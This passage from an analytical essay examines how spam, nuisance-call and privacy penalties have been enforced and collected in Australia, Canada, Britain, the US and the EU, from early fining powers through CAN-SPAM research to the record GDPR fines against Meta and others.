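Court proceedings can also be slow. V Marketing called numbers on Australia's Do Not Call Register between March and September 2017. The regulator filed its case in April 2019, and the court did not order the company to pay A$1.5 million and its director A$60,000 until 2025, according to ACMA (2025). At the 10% discount rate used earlier, a penalty paid seven and a half years later costs the company about half its face value.

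The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) can impose penalties under Canada's anti-spam law without going to court, up to C$10 million for an organisation and C$1 million for an individual. Submissions about Compu-Finder started arriving three days after the law took effect. The company had sent marketing emails without consent, some with an unsubscribe link that did not work properly. Eight months later, the commission's chief enforcement officer issued a C$1.1 million penalty. The company had 30 days to pay or contest it, and could also negotiate an undertaking (CRTC, 2015).

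Compu-Finder contested it. In October 2017 the full commission upheld the violations but reduced the penalty to C$200,000 (CRTC, 2017). That was still about two years' profit for the company, which had annual revenue of about C$1.5 million and profits of about C$100,000, according to Mondaq (2017), and had begun insolvency proceedings in 2016. The commission had made an even steeper cut a year earlier, when it lowered a penalty on Blackstone Learning from C$640,000 to C$50,000 for more than 385,000 messages. DWW's *First written decision of CRTC on Canadian antispam legislation reduces monetary penalty* explains that the commission saw the aim as deterrence without truly penal consequences.

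Those reductions were defensible, since a penalty that destroys a small training company is larger than necessary to make it comply. But they also meant that Canada's first large penalties were higher than what a company would eventually pay.

### Britain tightens its rules in stages

Britain's opt-in rule carried no fines for its first seven years. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), successor to the Data Protection Registrar, still relied on the Registrar's old power to order a company to stop. In 2011 the government allowed the ICO to impose fines of up to £500,000 for marketing breaches, as it already could for data protection breaches.

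The ICO first used the power against spam in November 2012, when it fined two owners of Tetrus Telecoms, a text-message business, a total of £440,000. One of them appealed, and in 2013 a tribunal cancelled his £300,000 fine. The law allowed a fine only if the breach was likely to cause "substantial damage or substantial distress", and the tribunal did not think that unwanted texts met that standard. The condition left a serious gap, because spam does a little harm to a great many people. The government removed it for marketing cases in April 2015, though the ICO still had to show a serious breach.

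By then it was also obvious that a director could let a fined company collapse and start again under a new name. From December 2018 the ICO could also fine directors personally, up to the same £500,000, where a company's breach happened with their consent or through their neglect. An Australian court had penalised a director in 2006, in the country's first spam case.

By then the cap looked low beside the fines for mishandling personal data, which from 2018 were linked to a company's worldwide turnover. Parliament had kept the penalties in the Data Protection Act 1998 for breaches of the marketing rules. The ICO was still relying on that Act in May 2026, when it announced a fine in *Glasgow-based energy company fined £160,000 for making unsolicited marketing calls* (2026).

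The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 closed the difference by raising the cap on marketing fines to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the Act's remaining data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026), and Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) lists the higher marketing fines among them. The ICO also gained the power to compel witnesses to attend interviews. Britain took just over 22 years from the start of the opt-in rule to introduce a penalty that could worry a large company.

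The new cap is in force, but the ICO cannot use it against older conduct. It said in *How we will regulate as the Data (Use and Access) Act commences* (2025) that it applies the law as it stood when a breach took place. In the 2025/26 financial year it issued ten marketing fines totalling £1,445,000, an average of £144,500, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point*. Its marketing fines in May 2026 were £300,000 and £240,000, both well within the old limit.

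### Unpaid fines

Many companies fined in this field don't pay. The worst figures come from the United States. By March 2019 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, had collected $6,790 of the $208 million it had imposed in fines for robocalls (automated calls), or about one dollar in every 30,000. Fox News' *The FCC has fined robocallers $208 million. It's collected $6,790* also reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had won $1.5 billion in robocall and Do Not Call cases since 2004 and collected $121 million, or 8%. The FTC's total includes refunds for fraud victims as well as penalties, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

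Part of the explanation is that the FCC cannot enforce its own fines and has to refer unpaid ones to the Justice Department. The defendants are the larger problem. When the FCC announced a record robocall fine, it noted that the parties had not responded to the proposed penalty.

Britain has collected a larger share of its fines, though still a minority. By September 2023, companies had paid £555,826 (23%) of the £2.44 million in fines that the ICO had issued since April 2022 for nuisance calls, texts and emails, according to its reply to a freedom of information request (ICO, 2023). Some of the rest may have arrived later, since the ICO accepts payment plans and insolvency cases can take years. An earlier count by The Register (2019) found that claims management firms, which solicit people to seek compensation, had paid £490,000 of £3.2 million, but the ICO could account for 85% of the money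 from data breach fines. Public bodies had received more of those fines than any other sector, and a hospital or council cannot close down to avoid paying.

The largest unpaid fine in The Register's count was £400,000, against Keurboom Communications, which made 99.5 million nuisance calls. The fine amounted to about 0.4 pence a call.

In a case from July 2026, the ICO fined Thermotech Wall and Loft Surveys, a home improvement company, £240,000 and a related firm £130,000 (*Two home improvement companies fined £370,000 for nuisance calls targeting vulnerable people*, 2026). Thermotech had made 575,000 calls to TPS numbers in six months. Its overseas call centre agents played lines recorded by voice actors so that people would think they were talking to someone in Britain. The ICO obtained WhatsApp messages between the director and the call centre, and in one of them somebody asked whether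 the plan was to "use TPS data until we get pinged and then close and repeat". The ICO announced no personal fine on the director.

In the deterrence condition, closing the company drives p, the chance of payment, towards zero. The 2025 Act multiplied the maximum fine, F, by 35, but a company with no money pays the same under the old or new maximum. Personal liability therefore matters more here than the turnover-based maximum.

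The ICO has other ways to pursue people who don't pay. It asks a court to wind up the company, which must then stop trading and have its assets sold. The order also brings in an insolvency practitioner, who can make claims against the directors. The ICO had won such orders against four companies when Decision Marketing's *ICO accelerates action to recover PECR wrecker fines* described the tactic, and the ICO reported four more in the first months of the 2026/27 financial year. It also refers directors to the Insolvency Service, which can seek to ban them from running any company. The ICO lists 25 directors banned for between three and a half and twelve years. The twelve-year ban went to a director of Reactiv Media, which the ICO had fined only £75,000.

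These bans are closer to taking away a licence than to a fine, and they still apply when a person moves to another company. But they usually come only after the first company has made its calls, received a fine and failed.

Some fines are unpaid because the company is appealing, not because it has vanished. The ICO was owed £25.9 million at the end of the 2023/24 financial year, but £21.6 million of that was under appeal, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO still owed nearly £26m in fines as appeals drag on*. The appellants included TikTok, which can afford to pay. In the *New Statesman*, Fitri counted 41 unpaid fines among the 160 that the ICO had issued since 2017 across data protection and marketing, and found that 34 companies had gone into liquidation.

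### Did CAN-SPAM reduce spam?

Compliance with CAN-SPAM started low and fell. One audit, which Kigerl summarises, checked whether messages taken from five email accounts had an honest subject line, a postal address and a working way to opt out. Six months after the law took effect, 14.3% complied, and two years later 5.7% did. The security firm MX Logic found even lower rates, never above 7% in the first year and below 1% in 2006, according to InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'*.

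Neither of these audits measured compliance before the Act, so they can't show what it changed. They also examined only the spam that people were still receiving, so they would have missed any businesses that stopped sending it because of the law.

The evidence on spam volume was no clearer. The FTC told Congress in 2005 that the amount of spam reaching its test accounts had levelled off, but MessageLabs, another security firm, reported that spam had risen from 60% to 80% of all email in the Act's first year.

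Kigerl's 2009 study was more careful. He took 2,071,965 spam messages that a software company had collected between 1998 and 2008 at addresses set up only to attract spam. He grouped them by month and ran an interrupted time series, which models the pattern in the monthly figures and then tests whether they shifted in January 2004. He found no significant change in the volume of spam, the share from American addresses, the share with an opt-out or the share with a postal address. The share with honest subject lines fell by about nine percentage points from 81%. That result is weak, because the decline had begun in 2002 and his software's classifications of subject lines often differed from a human reader's.

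The result for volume is also less conclusive than it sounds. Monthly spam counts varied so much that the 95% confidence interval around his estimate runs from a fall of about 55% to a rise of about 70%. He also tested for a sudden change when the law took effect, although deterrence would more likely build up as prosecutors won cases. The result supports little more than the conclusion that CAN-SPAM had no dramatic immediate effect.

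His later study, *Deterring Spammers*, dealt with the second problem by measuring enforcement itself. Kigerl used 5,490,905 messages from 1998 to 2013 and coded 13 measures of enforcement from news reports, including trials, convictions, fines and days in detention. Spam tended to be lower in the month after more trials and convictions, and when spammers spent more days in detention overall. Fines made no detectable difference. Spam tended to be higher when more detentions were reported, and Kigerl suggests this was because short detentions made the punishment look trivial.

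The pattern fits the collection figures, but I would not rely on it heavily. With 13 measures, there is a fair chance that one will look significant by luck, and the explanation for the detention result came after the result. Something else could also affect both enforcement and spam, such as the spread of botnets, networks of infected computers that spammers control remotely. Kigerl thinks fines fail because many spammers are rich enough to pay them. Judging by the American robocall record, a simpler possibility is that many of the fines were never paid.

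### McColo and the filters

The sharpest fall in spam in this period came from two companies cutting off a server host, not from a spam law. The host, McColo, was a Californian company whose customers included people running botnets. Complaints about it had achieved nothing. In November 2008 *The Washington Post* showed the results of an investigation to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and both disconnected it. The infected computers in the botnets lost contact with their controllers and stopped sending spam.

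Clayton's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009) confirmed the drop in spam using the records of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Google (2009) measured a 70% fall. The spammers had lost their control servers but were still free to find others. By January 2009, spam had grown by 156% from its new low, to roughly three-quarters of its old level. It recovered fully after four months, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009).

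Anyone comparing early 2008 with December 2008 could therefore have credited CAN-SPAM with a drop in spam that two network companies caused. Kigerl's first study mostly avoids this problem because its test date is 2004 and only its last two months of data follow the shutdown. His second study covers both the shutdown and the recovery, but the published summary mentions neither.

Filtering causes a different confusion, because a user's inbox can get cleaner while the volume of spam rises. Before the shutdown, the provider in Clayton's study rejected between 32% and 56% of spam without its content filter having to examine it. Better filters may also increase the volume, since a spammer who gets fewer messages through has a reason to send more. Kigerl avoided part of this problem by using bait addresses to count messages that an ordinary user would never see.

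### Canada, and the senders a regulator can reach

Canada's law had a measurable effect, mostly on businesses that worried about the law. Cloudmark (2015), an email security company, compared email before and after July 2014. Spam sent from Canada fell by 37%, and Canadians received 29% less email of all kinds. Spam made up 16.5% of the email they received before that date and 16.6% after, according to ITBusiness.ca's *CASL reduces spam received by Americans, but not Canadians*.

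That headline does not follow from the figures. If total email fell by 29% and spam's share of it stayed the same, the number of spam messages also fell by about 29%. But the law is unlikely to explain the whole fall. About 53% of the spam Canadians received came from the United States, so at most 47% came from Canada, and a 37% cut in that part would have reduced the total by only about 17%. The rest must come from some deterrence of American senders, an unrelated fall, or differences in how Cloudmark counted. Nobody can tell which without a comparison country that had no new law.

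The Canadian government still cites the 37% and 29% as evidence that the law worked. It adds that the world's spam rate fell from 90% in 2015 to 45.1% in 2021, though ISED's *Canada's anti-spam legislation* credits several factors. The 90% figure looks doubtful, since Symantec put the rate at 66% for 2013. In any case, a law that binds people who send messages to Canada can explain only a small part of such a large worldwide fall.

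The drop in legitimate email is more persuasive. Cloudmark attributed it to the strict consent rule, which stopped marketers from building lists through shared promotions and easily missed tick boxes. Ken Simpson, who ran a Vancouver anti-spam company, told ITBusiness.ca that the first large penalties had made anyone operating in a "grey area" take steps to comply, while spammers abroad seemed unconcerned. The grey-area businesses had customers, bank accounts and a Canadian address, so they had reason to fear a maximum penalty of C$10 million.

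Spam laws therefore work best on senders whom a regulator can find and who have something to lose. A botnet operator in another country is hard to identify, and Kigerl cites an estimate that the authorities catch only 5% of malware writers and other cybercriminals. At that rate, a fine would have to be about 20 times the gain to deter them, and larger still to make up for delays and unpaid fines. British nuisance callers fall in between. The ICO can identify the company, often within months, but the person behind it can abandon the company, so the sanction has to reach that person.

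The FTC successfully sued Acquinity, a Florida business that, according to Cloudmark, earned more than $100 million a year at its peak, much of it from illegal or exploitative schemes. Soon after the suit began, the number of Romanian internet addresses sending spam started to fall sharply. Cloudmark asked whether this was a coincidence, and the timing alone doesn't show whether the suit caused the drop.

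Companies that are easy to trace can break spam laws too. In August 2024 the security camera company Verkada agreed to pay $2.95 million over claims that it had flooded potential customers with emails, which the FTC called its largest CAN-SPAM penalty. Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's best-known companies, received a A$3.5 million penalty for breaking the Spam Act and another of A$7.5 million a year later. It had wrongly classed marketing messages as something else, so it sent them to people who had opted out, and in some it told recipients that they could not unsubscribe. Chambers' *The latest prosecutions under the Spam Act* notes that the bank also had to accept a three-year undertaking, enforceable in court, and an independent review of its practices. The review may well have mattered more than the penalties to a bank with billions in profit.

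## 2001 to 2018: European privacy offices gain the power to fine

While spam regulators were winning their first penalties, most European privacy offices could not fine a company that misused personal data. National parliaments gave them this power one country at a time, over about 15 years. In May 2018, the GDPR extended it to almost every office in the European Union. The exceptions were Denmark and Estonia, whose legal systems do not provide for administrative fines. In Denmark, the courts impose the fines instead.

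### What the 1995 directive left open

The EU directive of October 1995, which led Sweden to drop its licences, obliged each member state to have an independent data protection authority that could investigate, intervene (for example, by ordering an organisation to erase data), and go to court or report a breach to the judicial authorities. An office that could only make recommendations no longer met the standard. But the directive did not require fines. Article 24 required governments to "lay down the sanctions to be imposed in case of infringement" and left them to choose the sanctions and who imposed them, so a country could comply by leaving all punishment to its criminal courts.

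The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, in *Data Protection in the European Union* (2010), compared the powers of data protection authorities in all 27 member states, using national studies from February 2009. Only some authorities could impose fines. Britain's could issue orders, but both it and Belgium's could only negotiate over money. The authorities in Austria, Hungary and Poland could tell an organisation to stop breaking the law but could not enforce the instruction. Belgium's and Germany's could not order an organisation to erase data, although the EU's data protection directive expressly mentions that power.

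Where fines existed, the agency often found them too low or too rare to deter anyone. Authorities in 11 countries lacked the money or staff to do their whole job. Only 28% of people in the EU had heard of their national authority, which was a serious weakness because authorities learned of many breaches through complaints.

The European Commission can sue a government that fails to carry out a directive, but Article 24 gave it very little basis for suing over fines. The date when each country's privacy office gained the power to fine therefore depended on national politics, as four countries show.

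| Country | Office created | General power to fine | First fine | Maximum before the GDPR | What prompted the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1992 law, opened 1994 | From the start | Mid-1990s | About €600,000 | Constitution of 1978 and the Schengen agreement |
| France | 1978 | August 2004 | June 2006: €45,000, Crédit Lyonnais | €150,000, or €300,000 for a repeat; €3 million from October 2016 | The 1995 directive |
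| Britain | 1984 | Law of May 2008, in force April 2010 | November 2010: £100,000, Hertfordshire County Council | £500,000 | The loss of 25 million people's records |
| Netherlands | 1989 | January 2016 | November 2018: €600,000, Uber | €820,000, or 10% of turnover | A long campaign by the regulator |

### Spain starts with fines and France adds them

Spain's office had the power to fine from the start, with no earlier advisory stage. The constitution of 1978, written after the Franco dictatorship, required Parliament to limit the use of computers to protect privacy, and the Schengen agreement on open borders required members to have data protection laws. Spain passed its law in 1992, late enough to learn from other countries, and allowed the new agency to impose fines of up to 100 million pesetas, about €600,000. By the late 2000s the agency was imposing roughly €20 million in fines a year,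 all on private organisations and individuals because it could not fine public bodies.

France took 26 years to reach the same point. Its privacy office, the CNIL, could warn an organisation or report it to prosecutors. Between 1978 and 2004 it issued 61 warnings and made 36 reports to prosecutors, according to CNIL's *25e rapport annuel 2004* (2005). Organisations declared more than a million files in that period, or about 16,000 for each warning. The CNIL had 80 staff posts in 2004 and calculated that it would need 191 to match Poland's ratio of staff to population.

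The law of 6 August 2004 put the directive into effect in France, almost six years after the deadline. It gave the CNIL a sequence of steps much like Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid:

1. The CNIL sends the organisation a formal notice, with between ten days and three months to correct the problem.
2. If the organisation complies, the case ends.
3. If it doesn't, one member of the CNIL writes a report proposing a sanction, and the organisation can reply.
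4. A panel of six other members decides. It can impose a fine, order the organisation to stop using the data, or withdraw an authorisation.

The law capped fines at €150,000 for a first breach and €300,000 for a repeat. It also capped a company's repeat fine at 5% of turnover, which lowered the limit only for firms with a turnover under €6 million. The government's own files were exempt from fines.

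In June 2006 the CNIL fined the bank Crédit Lyonnais €45,000 for wrongly entering customers in the Bank of France's national records of people with payment problems and for obstructing the investigation. Privacy Laws & Business' *PL&B International Enews Issue 47* called the fine "substantial". That year the CNIL imposed 11 fines, from €300 to €45,000, totaling €168,300, according to its *27e rapport d'activité 2006*. Spain's agency was collecting far more in penalties under a similar maximum.

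The CNIL's members did not see the small total as a failure. They had sent 94 formal notices in 2006, and 82% of the recipients had complied. Philippe Nogrix, who prepared the Crédit Lyonnais case, still preferred persuasion to constraint, but he said that the new powers had changed how organisations saw the rules and that the fine had improved conduct across the banking profession. This matches the theory that a power to punish can influence behaviour even when it is rarely used. But the evidence comes from the regulator itself, and there is no earlier compliance rate to compare with the 82%.

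France raised its maximum privacy fine to €3 million in October 2016. The EU had already adopted the GDPR, which replaced that limit about 19 months later.

### Britain after the lost discs

In October 2007 Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, lost two unencrypted discs in the post. The discs held the bank details, addresses and National Insurance numbers of every family claiming child benefit, about 25 million people. In the ICO's *Loss of UK child benefit data*, Richard Thomas, then the Information Commissioner, remembers the Chancellor of the Exchequer asking him to keep the news quiet for two days in case the discs turned up. The Chancellor told Parliament on 20 November. The tax authority then posted 7.25 million letters of apology, each printed with the claimant's name, address, National Insurance number and child benefit number. The House of Commons Justice Committee's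 *Protection of Private Data* (2008) warned that these letters could help identity thieves.

Thomas could do little about any of it. He told the committee that his main sanction was an enforcement notice, which his office had been able to issue since 1984. He could not fine anyone, and the law exempted government departments from prosecution, as the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth noted at the time. He also needed an organisation's consent to inspect it. Private offenders could be prosecuted, but they also faced little punishment. When his office prosecuted Ian Kerr, who had kept a secret file on 3,213 construction workers, the court fined Kerr £5,000 for failing to register, according to SCL's *Data Protection Enforcement Powers* (2011).

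Thomas had already complained about these limits. In August 2007 a House of Lords committee had asked the government to examine urgently whether his office was enforcing good standards in business. The government refused, calling the existing regime "fit for purpose". The day after the Chancellor's statement, the prime minister promised that the Commissioner could make spot checks on government departments.

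The power to fine began as a proposal for a criminal offence. Thomas wanted Parliament to make reckless or repeated security breaches a crime, and the Liberal Democrat peer Lady Miller proposed adding such an offence to a criminal justice bill already going through Parliament. On 23 April 2008 the Lords passed her amendment by 134 votes to 130, against the government's wishes, according to UK Parliament's *Criminal Justice and Immigration Bill* (2008). Chris Pounder, a specialist in information law, told Out-Law that the government could accept an offence it knew was too broad, have its MPs reject the amendment and face headlines about dithering, or offer something else. It offered a civil fine, which Pounder thought surprised even the Commissioner.

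The bill became law on 8 May, 15 days after the Lords vote. Under the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008*, the Commissioner could fine an organisation for a serious breach that was likely to cause substantial damage or distress. The organisation also had to have acted deliberately, or to have failed to take reasonable steps when it knew of the risk or was in a position to know. Ministers later set the maximum fine at £500,000, and the power took effect only on 6 April 2010.

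The ICO first used its power to fine on 24 November 2010. It fined Hertfordshire County Council £100,000 because staff had twice faxed highly sensitive information to the wrong people, including details of a child sexual abuse case. It fined the employment services company A4e £60,000 for losing an unencrypted laptop with information on 24,000 people, according to SCL's *First Data Breach 'Fines'* (2010). Both cases closely resembled the lost discs, the kind of careless handling that had led Parliament to create the power. The ICO did not fine companies whose business was built on personal data until some years later.

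The lost discs led "directly" to the new powers, as Thomas says. He also credits 515 later losses of data by government, but most of those must have come after Parliament had voted for fines. He dates the powers to an Act of 2009, but that Act strengthened inspections.

### The Netherlands waits until 2016

The Dutch office opened in 1989. For years it could fine an organisation only for failing to notify it of data processing, and the fine could not exceed €4,500. It did have a strong power to give orders, since it could set a deadline and charge the organisation a fixed sum for every day or week it failed to comply after that.

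Jacob Kohnstamm, who chaired the office from 2004, repeatedly asked for a general fining power, and the coalition government formed in 2012 promised one. The government added it to a bill that required organisations to report data breaches, and the law took effect in January 2016. No single scandal preceded the change. The maximum fine was €820,000, or 10% of annual turnover if that was too small to be a suitable punishment. But unless the violation was deliberate or grossly negligent, the office could fine an organisation only after it had disobeyed a binding instruction.

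The first published fine under these rules appears to be the €600,000 imposed on Uber in November 2018. Hackers had taken data on 57 million Uber users worldwide in 2016, including 174,000 people in the Netherlands, and the company had concealed this for a year. By the time of the fine, the GDPR had replaced the Dutch law for new breaches, so the national fining power, which the Netherlands had argued over for years, covered less than two and a half years of conduct.

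### One case against Google in four countries

In 2012 Google merged the privacy policies of about 60 services so that it could combine what it knew about each user. Several European authorities investigated together and concluded that Google had broken the law, but each then had to use its own national powers. Their responses are a rare chance to compare different kinds of teeth on the same conduct:

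- Spain fined Google €900,000 in December 2013.
- France fined it €150,000 in January 2014, the maximum for a first breach, and made it post a notice of the decision on its French home page for 48 hours.
- The Netherlands, which could not yet fine, ordered changes in December 2014 and threatened payments of up to €15 million if Google did not comply.
- Britain imposed no fine. In January 2015 Google signed an undertaking to make its policy clearer.

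The French fine equaled less than two minutes of Google's revenue. Viviane Reding, the EU justice commissioner, called it "pocket money". Yet Google went to France's highest administrative court to avoid two days of bad publicity from the notice on its home page, and lost. It made no such effort to suspend the fine.

The Dutch threat was a hundred times the French fine, even though France had the power to fine and the Netherlands did not. Google could also avoid paying the Dutch penalty by changing its future practices, whereas a company owes a fine for past conduct even if it reforms. Google revised its policy in 2015. Nobody can say how much each country contributed to the change, because Google was dealing with them all at once, but the Spanish and French fines alone had not settled the matter.

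### What £500,000 meant to Facebook

Cambridge Analytica's data came from a personality quiz app whose developer had collected information on the Facebook friends of everyone who installed it. In October 2018 the ICO fined Facebook £500,000 for giving app developers this access without clear consent and for doing too little to check on them. This was the maximum under the old law, which applied because the breaches ran from 2007 to 2014, before the GDPR took effect in May 2018.

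The fine, then worth about $645,000, equaled roughly six minutes of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion. Under the GDPR, the maximum would have been 4% of the previous year's revenue of $40.7 billion, or about $1.6 billion, some 2,500 times as much.

A maximum this low makes the other terms in the deterrence condition irrelevant. Even if the ICO had been certain to catch the company and had collected the fine the same day, £500,000 would have deterred it only if it expected to gain less than that. The profit from misusing data generally grows with the number of users, while a fixed maximum stays the same. A legislature that sets the maximum with local councils and small firms in mind effectively chooses not to deter the largest companies.

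Facebook appealed anyway, arguing that the ICO had no evidence that British users' data had reached Cambridge Analytica. It also alleged bias, and in June 2019 the tribunal ordered the ICO to disclose documents about how it made its decision. The ICO appealed that order. The two sides settled in October 2019. Facebook paid the £500,000 without admitting liability, and both dropped their appeals.

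Facebook spent a year in litigation over a fine worth six minutes of its revenue, probably because users and other regulators could cite the finding that it had broken the law against it. The fine therefore had more force than its size suggests, but the ICO also spent a year on legal work to defend the largest penalty it could impose.

### Making the GDPR's fines

The European Commission proposed to replace the directive with a regulation, which applies in every member state without national legislation. This would end most of the differences between countries, some of whose privacy offices could not fine at all. The penalties were modelled on competition law, which lets the Commission fine a company up to 10% of its turnover.

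The percentage changed repeatedly between 2011 and 2016. The table shows what each version would have meant for a company with a turnover of €10 million and one with a turnover of €40 billion.

| Version | Maximum fine for a company | Turnover of €10 million | Turnover of €40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked Commission draft, late 2011 | 5% of worldwide turnover | €500,000 | €2 billion |
| Commission proposal, January 2012 | 2% | €200,000 | €800 million |
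| European Parliament, March 2014 | €100 million or 5%, whichever is higher | €100 million | €2 billion |
| Council of national governments, June 2015 | 2% | €200,000 | €800 million |
| Final text, April 2016 | €20 million or 4%, whichever is higher | €20 million | €1.6 billion |

Lobbying began before the Commission published its proposal. The American government sent the Commission objections to a leaked draft, and the published version set a lower percentage for fines and lacked a clause restricting foreign governments' access to Europeans' data. Other parts of the Commission had also objected to the draft, so the Americans were not solely responsible for the changes. In Parliament, Jan Philipp Albrecht, the German Green who led the work on the bill, faced nearly 4,000 amendments, then a record. In early 2013 a group of activists and journalists launched LobbyPlag, a website showing that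 some of these amendments matched papers from Amazon, eBay and industry associations word for word.

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's documents on mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, including its access to data held by American internet companies. After repeatedly postponing its vote on the bill, Parliament's committee approved a text in October that included fines of 5% or €100 million and restored the clause on foreign governments. The full Parliament backed it in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10.

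Snowden's disclosures probably explain the size of that majority better than they explain the 5% figure, since Commission staff had written 5% into a draft 18 months before the disclosures. The disclosures had much less effect on national governments. The Council took another 15 months to agree its position, and then went back to the 2% that the Commission had proposed.

Negotiators from the three institutions settled on 4% in December 2015. The maximum for less serious breaches, such as poor record-keeping, is half that of serious ones, at €10 million or 2%. The Snowden disclosures kept influencing the talks through the EU's Court of Justice as well as through Parliament. In October 2015 the court struck down the main agreement for sending personal data to the United States, in a case that the Austrian law student Max Schrems had brought because of the disclosures.

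Companies and governments did win a less visible change, the removal of the duty to fine. Under the Commission's proposal, an authority "shall impose a fine" for the breaches on its list, with an exception for some first and unintentional ones. The final text doubled the maximum fine but lets the authority choose between a fine and other measures, such as a warning or an order, and requires any fine to be proportionate. Proportionality is the main protection for a small firm, because the €20 million maximum applies to every company with a turnover below €500 million, for which it exceeds 4% of turnover.

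### Does scandal bring teeth?

The British case is the best evidence that scandals lead governments to give privacy regulators more power to punish. The government defended the old regime in autumn 2007, then lost discs of personal data, and had legislated for fines by May 2008. Germany's experience is similar. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights describes a series of scandals there over companies secretly monitoring employees and trading in personal data, and in 2008 the supermarket chain Lidl accepted fines of €1.4 million. From September 2009, German authorities could also stop a company from processing data, and the maximum fine rose.

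But the French, Spanish and Dutch authorities gained the power to fine without a comparable scandal. Schütz summarises a 2011 study by the legal scholar Francesca Bignami that offers another explanation. Comparing France, Britain, Germany and Italy, she found that data protection authorities had become more alike in both law and practice, combining self-regulation with threats of inspection and punishment. She attributed this partly to the spread of rules through the EU. On this account, the directive and the example of neighbouring countries would eventually have led to fining powers even without a scandal.

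Some scandals brought no new powers over those they exposed. In June 2006 American newspapers revealed that the US government had been monitoring payments through SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between the world's banks. That November, Europe's data protection authorities concluded that SWIFT had broken European rules, CNIL reported. In 2009 Belgium's own authority still could not impose fines or order the erasure of data, and it gained the power to fine only with the GDPR in 2018. Snowden's disclosures were mainly about intelligence agencies. They helped to create the GDPR's large fines for companies, but the GDPR does not cover national security, so it created no fines for the agencies.

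Britain's 2008 Act offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. From 2006 Thomas had also campaigned for prison sentences for people who unlawfully obtain personal data, after an investigation found that hundreds of journalists had bought information from a private detective. The government put the sentences in the same bill. A briefing published by Discover Leveson describes "substantial positive Select Committee interest" in the proposal and a lack of controversy in its early stages. Newspapers then lobbied against it, and the final Act only allowed ministers to introduce prison terms later by order.

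In 2011 the newspaper phone-hacking scandal became far bigger than anything Thomas had uncovered. Judge Brian Leveson's public inquiry into it recommended in 2012 that ministers bring the prison terms into effect. They did not, and the Data Protection Act 2018 kept the offence punishable only by a fine.

The proposals for fines and prison sentences had the same sponsor and the same bill, and each had a scandal behind it. They differed mainly in who opposed them. Fines for losing data threatened government departments that had just embarrassed themselves and companies that had not organised against an unexpected measure. Prison sentences threatened newspapers, which ministers were reluctant to antagonise. Britain's fines also depended on a bill already being before Parliament, and they passed the Lords narrowly. If two peers had changed sides, the vote would have tied and the amendment would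 have failed.

Even without the lost discs, the GDPR would have brought fines to Britain in May 2018. By that measure, the loss of the discs brought the power to fine forward by about eight years.

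## 2018 to 2026: what European privacy regulators did with large fines

Under the GDPR, European privacy offices began to impose fines that a large company would notice. By January 2026 these came to €7.1 billion, about €1.2 billion of it from the previous year, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), an annual count by an international law firm. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) imposed €4.04 billion of the total, or 57%. By September 2026 the Irish fines had reached about €4.5 billion, but companies had paid barely €20 million, according to the Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

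### Four companies, two small countries

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Fines* lists every fine it has imposed and what happened to each one. As of April 2026, Meta and its subsidiaries Instagram and WhatsApp accounted for €2.85 billion, or 71% of the total. Adding TikTok (€875 million) and LinkedIn (€310 million) brings the share to 99.9%. The other 23 fines, on banks, councils, a credit union, the child welfare agency and others, totaled €3.75 million.

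Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million in 2021. Amazon and three other companies accounted for two-thirds of all the fines in Europe, and all four have their European headquarters in Ireland or Luxembourg.

France came second, with €1.1 billion. DLA Piper warns that this figure is inflated because it includes fines under separate rules on cookies, the small files websites use to track visitors. The cookie rules let each country's authority act against a foreign company directly. The French regulator, the CNIL, used them in September 2025 to fine Google €325 million and the clothing retailer Shein €150 million. Those two fines and one Irish fine on TikTok made up about €1 billion of the €1.2 billion in fines that year.

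### One regulator leads, and the others can overrule it

Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the authority in the country of its main European establishment. That authority is the DPC for Meta, Google, TikTok, LinkedIn, Apple and Microsoft. The procedure, known as the one-stop shop, has four stages:

1. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities whose residents the case affects.
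2. They have four weeks to object, with reasons.
3. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the heads of the national authorities sit. The board first needs a two-thirds majority. If it can't reach one within two months, a simple majority is enough.
4. The lead authority must issue a final decision that follows the board's ruling.

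The WhatsApp case shows how much the later stages can matter. In late 2018 the DPC began investigating whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data. Its draft decision two years later proposed a fine of €30–50 million. Eight authorities objected, and the regulators could not reach a consensus, according to DeBandt's *WhatsApp Ireland ruling in case C-97/23 P unlocks direct challenges*. In July 2021 the board told the DPC to find additional breaches, to take all of them into account when setting the fine, and to consider the turnover of the whole Facebook group. The final fine was €225 million, at least four and a half times the draft figure but only about 0.3% of the group's 2020 revenue. The law allowed up to 4%.

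The board went further in the case that produced the largest GDPR fine so far. The DPC had proposed ordering Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, without a fine. The board insisted on one, and in May 2023 the DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion. A few months earlier the board had made the DPC raise its fines for Facebook's and Instagram's use of personal data in advertising, to a total of €390 million. The transfers case goes back to a complaint Max Schrems made in 2013, and the advertising case began in 2018 with complaints from noyb, the campaign group he had since founded. noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025) argues that the DPC had to be pushed into both fines, and the draft decisions support this. The two fines make up almost 40% of Ireland's total as of April 2026.

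The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, another campaign group, reported in *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023) that the board had overruled 75% of the DPC's decisions in EU cases. That percentage is based on few cases, since the EDPB (2023) counted only 11 binding decisions of any kind by the end of that year. The DPC sued the board for ordering it to open a fresh investigation into Meta, and lost in January 2025.

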